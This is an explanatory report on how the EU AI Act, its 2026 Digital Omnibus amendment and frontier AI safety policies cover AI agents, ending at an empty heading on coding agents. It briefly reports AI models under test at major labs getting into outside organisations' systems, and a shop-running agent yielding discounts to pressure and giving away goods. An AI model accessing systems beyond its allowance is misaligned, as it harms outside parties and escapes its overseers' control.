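# AI agents in the EU AI Act and in frontier developers' safety policies

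## What AI agents are and how a rule can fail to govern them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, using tools, with limited human involvement along the way. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write and test software, screen job applications and process invoices. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and the safety policies that leading AI developers write for themselves can both apply to agents, but neither is organized around them. The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models, and the company policies deal mainly with models and their dangerous capabilities.

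### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. A model on its own can write that a refund is due, but it cannot pay one. Developers therefore add scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A tool is any program through which the agent can fetch information or change something, such as a search engine or a payment system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more models and that operate and act within an environment.

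Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived cracked. The scaffolding passes the message to the model, together with the shop's refund policy and a list of the available tools. The model produces a short plan and a request to look up the order. The scaffolding runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The order is nine days old and within the policy, so the model outputs a request for a refund. The payment system returns an error because the card has expired. With that error in its input, the model produces a new plan to offer store credit and open a ticket for an employee. The loop of planning, acting and observing runs until the complaint is settled or the scaffolding stops it, without anyone at the shop approving the steps along the way.

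*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes nine common kinds of agent, including customer service agents. The agent in the kettle case has all five traits the paper identifies. It breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. Nannini, Smith and colleagues consider tool use the main difference between an agent and a standalone language model.

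The developer decides how much a person takes part in an agent's work. Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They show how the same model with the same tools could run at any of these levels. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has a lot of autonomy but very little agency. A test of what a model can do therefore doesn't show how closely anyone supervises it in use, and a rule based on such tests has the same limitation.

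### Why definitions differ

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives a working description of an agent in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, one of its help pages for the Act. Under this description, an agent must be able to take in and process input from its environment and then carry out actions that may affect that environment, for instance by calling a function in another program. The description sets no conditions on goals, plans or human involvement, so a chatbot that looks up tomorrow's weather on request counts as an agent.

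*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents more narrowly, as systems that "independently take actions to pursue complex goals" under only limited human oversight. This excludes the weather chatbot, since one lookup is hardly a complex goal. The drawback is that "complex" and "limited" are both matters of degree. The kettle agent qualifies if it runs alone, but arguably not if the shop makes a clerk confirm every step, even though the model and tools are the same.

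Definitions of "agent" vary partly because of the word's history. The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, calls anything an agent that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. The European Commission adds that the line between agents and other AI is unclear and still changing, and that people use the term for different kinds of artefact. Definitions probably also vary with their purpose. A regulator who wants to know whether existing law covers agents loses little by defining them broadly, whereas scholars who argue that agents strain the law need a definition based on the trait that causes the strain, which is independence from people.

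### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, follows the logic of European product-safety law. For the riskier systems, a company must show that its product meets certain requirements before it goes on the market. Most duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. Others fall on the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties if they sell into the EU.

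The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. The top tier covers banned practices, of which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second tier covers high-risk systems, which must meet the most demanding requirements, including risk management, logging, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose (the use the provider states for it) appears on a list covering eight sensitive areas, such as employment and education. The third tier requires transparency, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. The fourth tier covers all other systems and adds no duties of its own. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an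 estimated 85% of systems would have fallen into this tier when the Commission was preparing its proposal.

Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. Their providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk that arises from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers of these models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises compliance. When an agent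 is built on another company's model, the Act therefore regulates both the model and the system around it, often with a different provider for each.

These parts apply in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and its list of frequently asked questions.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
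| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty to promote AI literacy among staff, and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of these, the bans, the literacy duty and the GPAI rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI-made sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; end of a grace period for marking synthetic content |
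| 2 August 2027 | GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 must comply; each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The last two dates are new. The high-risk rules for listed uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to meet them. The EU therefore passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It postponed only the high-risk chapter, leaving the GPAI and transparency dates unchanged apart from the short grace period for marking content. A company that sells an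 agent for ranking job applicants therefore does not have to meet any of the high-risk requirements until December 2027.

### Frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, METR itself introduced the concept in 2023 and companies began to publish such policies that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can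 revise them, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it.

### Four meanings of "gap"

Critics often say that these texts have a gap concerning agents. They may mean that a text does not name agents, does not cover them, covers them with duties that fit badly, or covers them with duties that nobody has explained or enforced. These problems need different remedies. Adding a definition would supply a missing name, but only a change of scope would cover agents that a law leaves out. Duties that fit badly need redrafting, or at least better technical standards. Where guidance and enforcement are missing, the remedy may be more staff and time rather than a new law.

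The absence of the word "agent" from a rule is the easiest of these to establish and proves the least. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act has no legal definition of "agent", an omission they regard as deliberate. The shop's kettle agent is still covered because it counts as an AI system, and since August 2026 the transparency rules have required that customers be informed they are dealing with a machine. Agents can also be named without anyone acquiring a duty, as happened at the Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, held breakout discussions on AI agents as one possible subject for its future advice.

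An agent designed exclusively for an army to plan supply convoys is a real gap in coverage, because the Act exempts military systems. Adding a definition of agents to the Act would not change that. The Act also exempts research and prototyping before release, but the limits of that exemption are disputed. During 2026, models being tested at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got into the systems of outside organisations. The lawyers and researchers interviewed for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) disagreed about how far the AI Office's powers extend to models that are not yet on the market. According to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic have made this a practical question.

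Company policies can leave things out in the same way. METR's survey lists advanced autonomy as a heading in Microsoft's policy, but for Meta's it lists only cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. By contrast, the Act covers agents in its lowest tier. Lawmakers defined AI systems broadly enough to include them, then chose to impose almost no obligations on them. Objections to that choice are about where the tiers are drawn, and they also apply to much software that is not an agent.

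The complaint about fit is harder to settle, because it rests on a judgement about what the duties are for. Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. The agent found suitable suppliers and stocked what employees wanted. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and at one point proposed to deliver goods in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version did better at Anthropic, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. These results built up over weeks of mostly sensible steps, and no single output accounts for them. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, and accuracy is a natural measure for a system that scores loan applications one at a time. Gardhouse and colleagues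 argue that it suits agents poorly, that robustness suits them better, and that the duty of human oversight is hard to reconcile with a product whose selling point is that it works largely alone. A vending machine is not a high-risk use, so these duties would not have applied to this agent, but a recruitment agent, which would have to meet them, could fail in the same way.

A duty can also fit agents well enough and still lack explanation or enforcement. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to datalawgy (2026) in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission published a draft for consultation in May, and it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Enforcement has also lagged. From August 2025, providers of new models with systemic risk had to manage that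 risk, including the risk from the models' use in agents, but for a year the AI Office had no power to compel them. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

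## Why the EU AI Act has no separate category for agents

The AI Act has no category for agents for two reasons. Lawmakers wrote most of it before agents were widely used, and they chose to define AI systems by what the systems do so they would not have to name each new way of building them. Writers who stress the timing tend to see the missing category as an omission that the EU should repair. Others stress the design and think the decision has held up fairly well.

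### The drafting history

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it entered into force in August 2024, before the "widespread use of AI agents". *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) says the Act "was not written with agents in mind".

Later discussions in the European Parliament fit this account. In November 2024 two of its members, Axel Voss and Svenja Hahn, asked the Commission to clarify the term "AI system", according to Table.Media's *What is an AI system?* (2025). They wanted to know how AI differs from simple statistical procedures, which suggests they worried the definition was too broad. Agents came up in July 2025, almost a year after the Act entered into force, when LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, spoke to one of Parliament's special committees. He recommended that developers build AI systems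 to refuse illegal actions, according to LawAI's summary, *Christoph Winter’s remarks to the European Parliament on AI Agents and Democracy* (2025).

The Act predates the spread of agents, but its drafters had some notion of them. An annex lists criteria for deciding whether a GPAI model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission points out that a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive. Those two features are most of what makes a system an agent. Lawmakers had considered both by 2024 and put them in the part of the Act that deals with models.

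Timing better explains some of the Act's background assumptions. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act tacitly assumes that a provider can define a system's boundaries when it goes into use, that the system's risks then stay fairly stable, and that duties divide neatly among clearly defined parties. A credit-scoring program more or less meets these assumptions, but an agent that gains access to a new payment system halfway through the year does not. Adding a definition of "agent" to the Act would not fix this mismatch.

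### Definition by function

Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act does not define agents because it "regulates AI systems, not architectural patterns". They say lawmakers chose a functional definition of AI systems so that they would not have to revise it whenever developers found a new way to build one.

There is a good reason to classify agents by use. Nannini and colleagues observe that the vast majority of agents share one basic construction, a language model that calls tools. How the law treats an agent depends on the field it works in, the kind of external actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that ranks job applicants and one that searches patent databases may run on nearly identical software, but only the first can keep someone from getting a job. A category for agents would group the two together despite this difference.

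The Act can also keep up with new technology without relying on definitions. The European Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof" and explains that the Commission can amend certain parts itself, including the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year, and the threshold at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Most other changes need the full legislative procedure. If agents proved dangerous in a new line of work, the Commission could propose adding that work to the list without having to define an agent.

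Lawmakers made one large exception to this method when they wrote separate rules for a kind of technology, GPAI models. They probably had little choice, because a model that can draft contracts, write code and tutor children has no single use by which to classify it. The exception shows that lawmakers were willing to add a category late in the negotiations when a technology did not fit the existing ones, which weakens any claim that the method alone ruled out a category for agents.

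So "deliberate" accurately describes the general approach, but it does not follow that lawmakers considered agents in particular and decided to leave them out. Under the same approach, the Act would not have mentioned agents even if the subject had never come up.

The 2026 amendment of the Act gave lawmakers a chance to add a category for agents, which were in wide use by then, but they did not add one. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, began as a simplification package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval at the end of June 2026, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Lawmakers did add a specific ban on "nudifier" apps, which make sexual deepfakes. They also changed the rules for cases where a company adapts another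 company's system for a high-risk use. The original provider must now help the new one comply, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system in that way. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this change relevant to agents because companies so often build them from other companies' components, but it applies to AI systems of every kind.

The date of the original text can't explain that. The subject also had an advocate. Sergey Lagodinsky, the MEP who had been pressing the Commission about agents, was rapporteur (the member in charge of drafting) for the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the package, according to the European Parliament's *Sergey Lagodinsky*. Still, it would be a mistake to read much into the result, because the package was meant to simplify the Act and the negotiators wanted to finish before the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August. Both aims weighed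 against creating a new legal category. The nudifier ban also fits the Act's usual method, because it prohibits a harmful use regardless of how the software is built.

The most plausible explanation is that agents were too rare before 2024 for anyone to press for a separate category, and that the functional definition later let lawmakers go without one. Their choice was reasonable only if the definition covers agents.

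### Article 3(1) applied to an agent

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system with six further features: autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every part of the definition, while Gardhouse and colleagues say only that most agents do. We can check this against the shop's kettle agent, which offered store credit when the refund failed.

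A system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, describes this as some degree of independence from human involvement. The kettle agent has plenty of independence when it runs alone, and some even if a clerk confirms each step, because it still works out the steps. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of how several legal systems treat agentic AI, calls the phrase "varying levels" a "profound mechanical misunderstanding", on the ground that autonomy in computer science is not a level or a slider. This seems overstated, since Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a setting with five levels. Even if the criticism were right, it would not take any agent outside the law, because a system that runs entirely alone has a great deal of autonomy.

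The definition says only that an AI system "may exhibit" adaptiveness after deployment, so the kettle agent meets this part of the definition whether or not it is adaptive. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's memory and its adjustment to feedback as adaptiveness. One could dispute this, because Recital 12 refers to self-learning that lets a system change while in use, and when the card fails, the kettle agent's input changes but its model does not.

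Objectives may be explicit or implicit. The kettle agent's instructions give it an explicit objective, to settle complaints in line with the refund policy. It may also have implicit ones that the model picked up in training, such as a tendency to please whoever is writing. According to Recital 12, a system's objectives can differ from its intended purpose. This matters when deciding which agents are high-risk, because the classification depends largely on purpose.

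The Act distinguishes AI from other software mainly by requiring that the system infer from its input "how to generate outputs". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) emphasizes the word "how" and gives the example of software that decides asylum cases. On this reading, the Act covers the program if it has inferred for itself how to decide, but not if it merely applies a complete set of rules written by people. The exact boundary is contested, partly because Recital 12 counts some logic-based techniques as AI. The question from Voss and Hahn also concerned this boundary.

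Agents that run on language models clearly meet the definition. The scaffolding around the model is ordinary code, but the model infers from a customer's message which tool to call and what to write, and the definition applies to the whole system. Because the test is inference, a program's power to act does not bring it under the Act. If the shop replaced its agent with a fixed script that refunds any order less than thirty days old, the script would pay out the same money with the same lack of supervision, but under the interpretation in *AI Act for the Working Programmer* the Act would not apply to it.

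### Whether an action is an output

The remaining elements are outputs and influence. An AI system generates "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The listed examples do not include actions.

In September 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP from Germany, asked the Commission how the Act would apply to agents and whether it planned a dedicated strategy for them. He had negotiated the Act for his parliamentary group with Kim van Sparrentak (Heinrich Böll Stiftung, *Sergey Lagodinsky*). *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that he cited risks from autonomous operation, interactions between systems and misuse, and pointed to rapid deployments by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of digital policy,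 replied with what she called "preliminary observations". Her reply raised the further question of whether agents always qualify as AI systems. Lagodinsky asked for clarification and warned that the current definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

The worry is plausible, because each of the listed outputs could be something a system gives to a person, who then acts on it. For example, a program predicts that a borrower will default, and a bank employee turns down the loan. The kettle agent instead sends a request directly to the payment system, and if the card is valid, money leaves the shop's account. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that agents do not fit regulatory frameworks in which the effects of AI always pass through a human user. A court that read "outputs"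 as things given to such a user might conclude that the definition covers what an agent writes but not the actions it takes.

There are reasons to doubt that a court would read it this way. The words "such as" leave the list open, and choosing to refund a customer is naturally called a decision anyway. Every action the kettle agent takes, including the failed refund, also begins as an output of its model, because the scaffolding only carries out what the model requests.

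Nannini and colleagues rely on the definition's final clause, on influencing "physical or virtual environments". They argue that this influence is what separates agents from models that only produce text, because agents can change something outside themselves. The clause helps but probably can't settle the matter alone, because a recommendation that persuades a clerk also influences an environment. The clause would therefore still mean something if the Act covered only systems that advise people.

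Other parts of the Act are harder to reconcile with a narrow reading. Article 5 bans certain AI systems that deploy subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) criticises the verb "deploys" for attributing strategic agency to software, and warns that it could lead regulators to look for what a system "intended" instead of asking who configured it and what patterns of output resulted. That criticism may be sound, but the wording is also evidence that the drafters were already thinking of AI systems as things that act.

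Self-driving cars are the most persuasive evidence that the Act treats actions as outputs. The European Commission mentions autonomous vehicles as a possible example of high-risk AI, and their software applies the brakes itself instead of recommending that a driver do so. If actions did not count as outputs, this software would not be an AI system, and it is very hard to believe that lawmakers intended that.

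None of this binds the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the Act is final. But the argument that agents fall outside Article 3(1) because they take actions looks weak. Lagodinsky's distinction is stronger as a criticism of duties that lawmakers designed around outputs, such as the accuracy requirement, than as a reason to doubt that the Act covers agents.

### The Commission's position

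The European Commission had been using the term "AI agents" in its policy documents before Virkkunen replied. Its *Apply AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 to encourage businesses and public bodies to adopt AI, lists agents as a technology alongside advanced general-purpose models. No legal duty depends on the term there, so the Commission could use it without defining it.

In April 2026, Virkkunen said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as having elements of general-purpose AI systems, and that the transparency rules for generative AI also apply to them (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). She added that the AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

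The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI *model* from a general-purpose AI *system*, which runs on such a model and can itself serve many purposes. An assistant that books flights, writes code and answers email on request fits the description of a general-purpose system well. The kettle agent is an AI system with a narrow purpose, because it only handles complaints, even though the model inside it could do far more. Virkkunen's word "mainly" leaves room for agents like this, but her statement does not cover how the Act treats them.

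On its help page about agents, the Commission makes three claims that commentators sometimes conflate. The first is that agents do not form a separate category. The second is that the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and GPAI models are "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for both apply. The third is that the Commission's regulatory considerations are "only preliminary at this stage". The page was online by early April 2026, when Nannini and colleagues cited it, and the Commission has since updated it.

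The argument for coverage is that an agent will typically contain at least one GPAI model and will also be an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system once a developer adds further components such as a user interface. This establishes that an agent is more than a model, but neither this argument nor the rest of the page addresses Lagodinsky's doubt about whether an action counts as an output.

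The words "typically" and "usually" probably don't conceal a class of agents that the law misses. The Commission explains that it can't be more precise while people use "agent" for such different things. It is hard to think of an agent that runs on a language model and is not an AI system. Even an agent that runs overnight on a server, with no screen or chat window, has scaffolding, which is a further component in the same sense, and Recital 97 mentions the user interface only as an example. A bot that follows fixed rules may well fall outside the Act, but so would any other program of that kind.

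A company that sells agents must work through the same questions as any other provider. Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, an update for members of the British trade association techUK, observes that the consequences follow from the classification "rather than from anything agent specific". The provider has to ask whether the agent interacts with people or generates content, in which case the transparency rules apply, and whether its use is on the high-risk list. The Act also prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and the Commission warns that providers may need to build safeguards into their agents to prevent either.

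When the Commission updated the page after the Omnibus, it changed the dates for the high-risk rules and noted that a code of practice on transparency had come out, but it kept the sentence about its "only preliminary" considerations. Its spokespeople have sounded much more certain. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown in AI development, one said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, as Soares reports. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

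These statements do not strictly contradict the help page, since the Commission can be sure that the Act covers agents and still be unsure how particular duties apply to them. But the page does not support the stronger claim that the rules are adequate. According to the page, the AI Office has invited bids for technical help with evaluating the safety and security of agents, which suggests that the Office is still working out how to measure the risks. As for the dedicated strategy that Lagodinsky asked about, the Commission writes that the Office will consider developing strategies "if need be".

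## When an agent counts as high-risk

Whether an AI agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on the job its provider intends it to do, and much less on how independently it works or how much damage it could cause. Once the delayed rules apply, only high-risk agents will have to meet the Act's most demanding requirements. The test is easy to apply to an agent built for one job, but hard to apply to an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

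### The two routes in Article 6

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can count as high-risk. One applies to products that EU safety law already regulates. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or if its provider intends it to be a safety component of one. The product must also be one that an outside body has to assess before it goes on sale.

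The Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. One that merely assists users or makes a product more convenient does not qualify. An agent built into an infusion pump would therefore qualify if its job is to stop the pump when the dose is too high, but probably not if it only explains the menus to nurses. However, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies whatever its provider intended, so the menu agent would count if a wrong answer could lead to an overdose.

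The other way an agent can count as high-risk is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers only particular uses within each area, so an agent is not high-risk merely because it works in one of them. In employment, for instance, the list includes evaluating job candidates but not answering a new employee's questions about company policy.

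The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. The provider's private hopes for how customers will use the product don't count. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market.

An agent's autonomy therefore makes almost no difference to whether it is high-risk. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026), intended purpose is the "only relevant determinant" under Annex III, and human involvement "has no effect" on the result. An agent for ranking job applicants is high-risk whether it sends out the rejections itself or a recruiter checks everything it does. The shop's kettle agent is not high-risk, even though it pays out money without anyone's approval. It would become high-risk if its developer also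 designed it to assess whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, because Annex III covers creditworthiness assessments of people.

### Agents that do only part of a task

Article 6(3) exempts some systems whose use is on the Annex III list. Its four exceptions cover systems that pose no significant risk of harm, typically because they do not materially influence a decision. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's draft.

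| What the provider intends the system to do | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Scheduling job interviews | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
| Improve the result of work a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in the finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detect patterns in past decisions | Auditing past hiring with anonymised data | Evaluating the individual recruiters who made the decisions |
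| Prepare for an assessment | Sorting applicants' degrees into standard categories | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exceptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's reliability, work performance or similar traits. Many recruitment agents therefore do not qualify for an exception, since an agent that reads a CV and evaluates the applicant is very likely profiling. But simply classifying people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

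Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus reduced the information they must submit but kept the duty to register. National authorities can ask for the assessment and overrule it, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

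The exceptions suit software that does one small, fixed job. An agent usually does small jobs as part of a larger one, and developers often divide the work among several agents. Suppose one agent extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the vacancy, and a third sends the ten best matches to a recruiter. The extraction alone might count as a preparatory task. The European Commission would treat the three agents as a single system because together they influence who gets an interview, and it explicitly extends this principle to agentic systems. Otherwise a developer could avoid the high-risk tier just by splitting a product into separate agents.

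A fourth agent that books interviews after the recruiter has chosen the candidates should stay exempt, because the Commission allows exceptions for procedural functions that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision. Another paragraph of the draft is harder to reconcile with this. It denies the exceptions to all systems that belong to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whatever their purpose. Read literally, this would make the booking agent high-risk just because it belongs to such a system. That is probably a drafting error. The paragraph cites an earlier one as its explanation, but the number given is for a passage about natural persons. The passage on agentic systems applies only where the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

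### Agents with no fixed purpose

The scheme assumes that a provider can say what its system is for, but the provider of a general-purpose agent can say only that the agent reads files, uses software and follows instructions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk, given that people could use them for purposes listed in Annex III.

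On the narrowest reading, general-purpose agents are not high-risk by default, because only the purpose stated by the provider counts. The Act's wording supports this reading. Annex III mostly covers systems "intended to be used" in certain ways, and the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" separately, as use outside the intended purpose. Article 25 also covers general-purpose systems that were not high-risk at first but become so when someone changes their purpose. That provision would have little effect if every general-purpose system were high-risk from the start.

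DLA Piper describes a version of this reading in which the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose by choosing its specific use. An employer that uses such a system to sort job applications may then take on a provider's obligations under Article 25. This suits the companies that sell general-purpose agents and places the duty on the party that knows what the agent is doing. But that party may be a small firm that had no part in building the agent and knows little about how it works.

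The alternative is to let authorities consider how people will foreseeably use a system. The practical argument for this is that a rejected job applicant is no better off if the provider's marketing didn't mention recruitment, and that providers should not be able to avoid their duties by keeping their descriptions vague.

This reading has little support in the law. When lawmakers banned "nudifier" apps in the Omnibus, they included systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The same law amended Article 6 without adding a comparable test, though lawmakers evidently could have written one. Foreseeability would also be a poor way to sort general-purpose agents, because almost any office task is a foreseeable use of an agent that can do office work.

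In its draft guidelines, the European Commission takes a position between the two. It starts from the provider's materials, including contracts and usage policies. If these present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, "in particular" where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An agent sold for "any task at work" would therefore be high-risk even if no customer had yet used it to assess anyone.

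Under the draft, a provider also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its examples or product positioning promote those uses. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises providers to avoid language that promotes high-risk uses unless they mean to sell a high-risk product.

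The Act clearly supports the Commission's position on disclaimers. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes promotional materials, so a provider whose advertisement shows an agent ranking applicants has specified that use, whatever its contract says. The Commission's rule for broadly applicable systems is easier to challenge because it infers a purpose from the lack of a limit, whereas the definition refers to the "specific context and conditions of use". A provider could argue that "any task at work" is too general to specify a use. The Commission could reply that the phrase specifies every use at work, and it is not obvious which argument a court would favour.

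Even if the rule survives, it may lead providers to change their documentation more than their agents. The passage on general-purpose systems concerns how providers describe the limits of use, and does not require them to build an agent that refuses to rank applicants. If two companies sold equally capable agents, one could stay out of the high-risk tier by describing those limits more carefully.

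The guidelines will not be binding even when final. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* gave the end of 2026 as the scheduled adoption date, and in September the European Commission's help page *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred readers to the draft. The draft took account of the delay to the high-risk rules, but it came out before the Omnibus became law, so the Commission will need to check its discussion of safety components against the Omnibus's new definition of the term. The Omnibus did not change the definition of intended purpose, so the dispute over general-purpose agents remains open.

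### An office assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells an office assistant, an agent that can open files, write documents and send email. In its advertising, instructions and contract, the company describes the agent as a tool for summarising and drafting business documents, and forbids customers to use it to assess job applicants or for any other purpose on the Annex III list. A customer buys it to summarise reports and meeting minutes. Neither use is on the list, so the agent is not high-risk. If the company had advertised it for any task at work, with no such limits, the agent would have been high-risk from the day it went on sale, at least under the draft.

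The customer's personnel department then connects the agent to a folder of job applications. This alone does not change the agent's classification, because the Act classifies agents by what they are for, not by which files they can open. If the department has the agent copy names, degrees and past employers into a searchable database, the agent is working in recruitment, but the European Commission gives an almost identical task as an example of an exempt one.

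Summaries of the applications are harder to classify. In the Commission's view, software that displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the recruitment heading, while software that produces competence profiles that affect the shortlist falls within it. A summary can be either, depending on what it includes. A list of jobs and dates probably doesn't make the agent high-risk. If the agent writes that an applicant "communicates well but lacks management experience", it has evaluated a person, and the exceptions probably no longer apply. The same request could produce either summary, so an employer could easily make the agent high-risk without noticing.

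Then a recruiter asks the agent to rank the forty applicants and name the best five. This use is clearly high-risk, because Annex III covers evaluating candidates and the Commission counts ranking as evaluation. The agent does not have to make the final decision, as long as it appreciably influences the people who do. The exception for narrow procedural tasks doesn't apply because ranking is too evaluative, and the exception for preparatory tasks doesn't apply because ranking produces a specific recommendation. Ranking the applicants also involves profiling, which would rule out the exceptions anyway. The use would still be high-risk if the recruiter read all forty applications afterwards. In one of the draft's examples, the Commission classifies a ranking tool as high-risk even though its users are free to override it, because they rely on its rankings as a primary input.

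Only the request has changed; the agent's model, scaffolding and access to files are the same as they were a minute earlier. Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever modifies a system's intended purpose after sale may become subject to a provider's obligations, but it is unclear whether typing a request counts as such a modification. If the personnel department writes a standing instruction to rank every batch of applications, it has arguably given the agent a new purpose. A single request looks more like misuse of a product with a different purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

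### A coding agent that can delete a database

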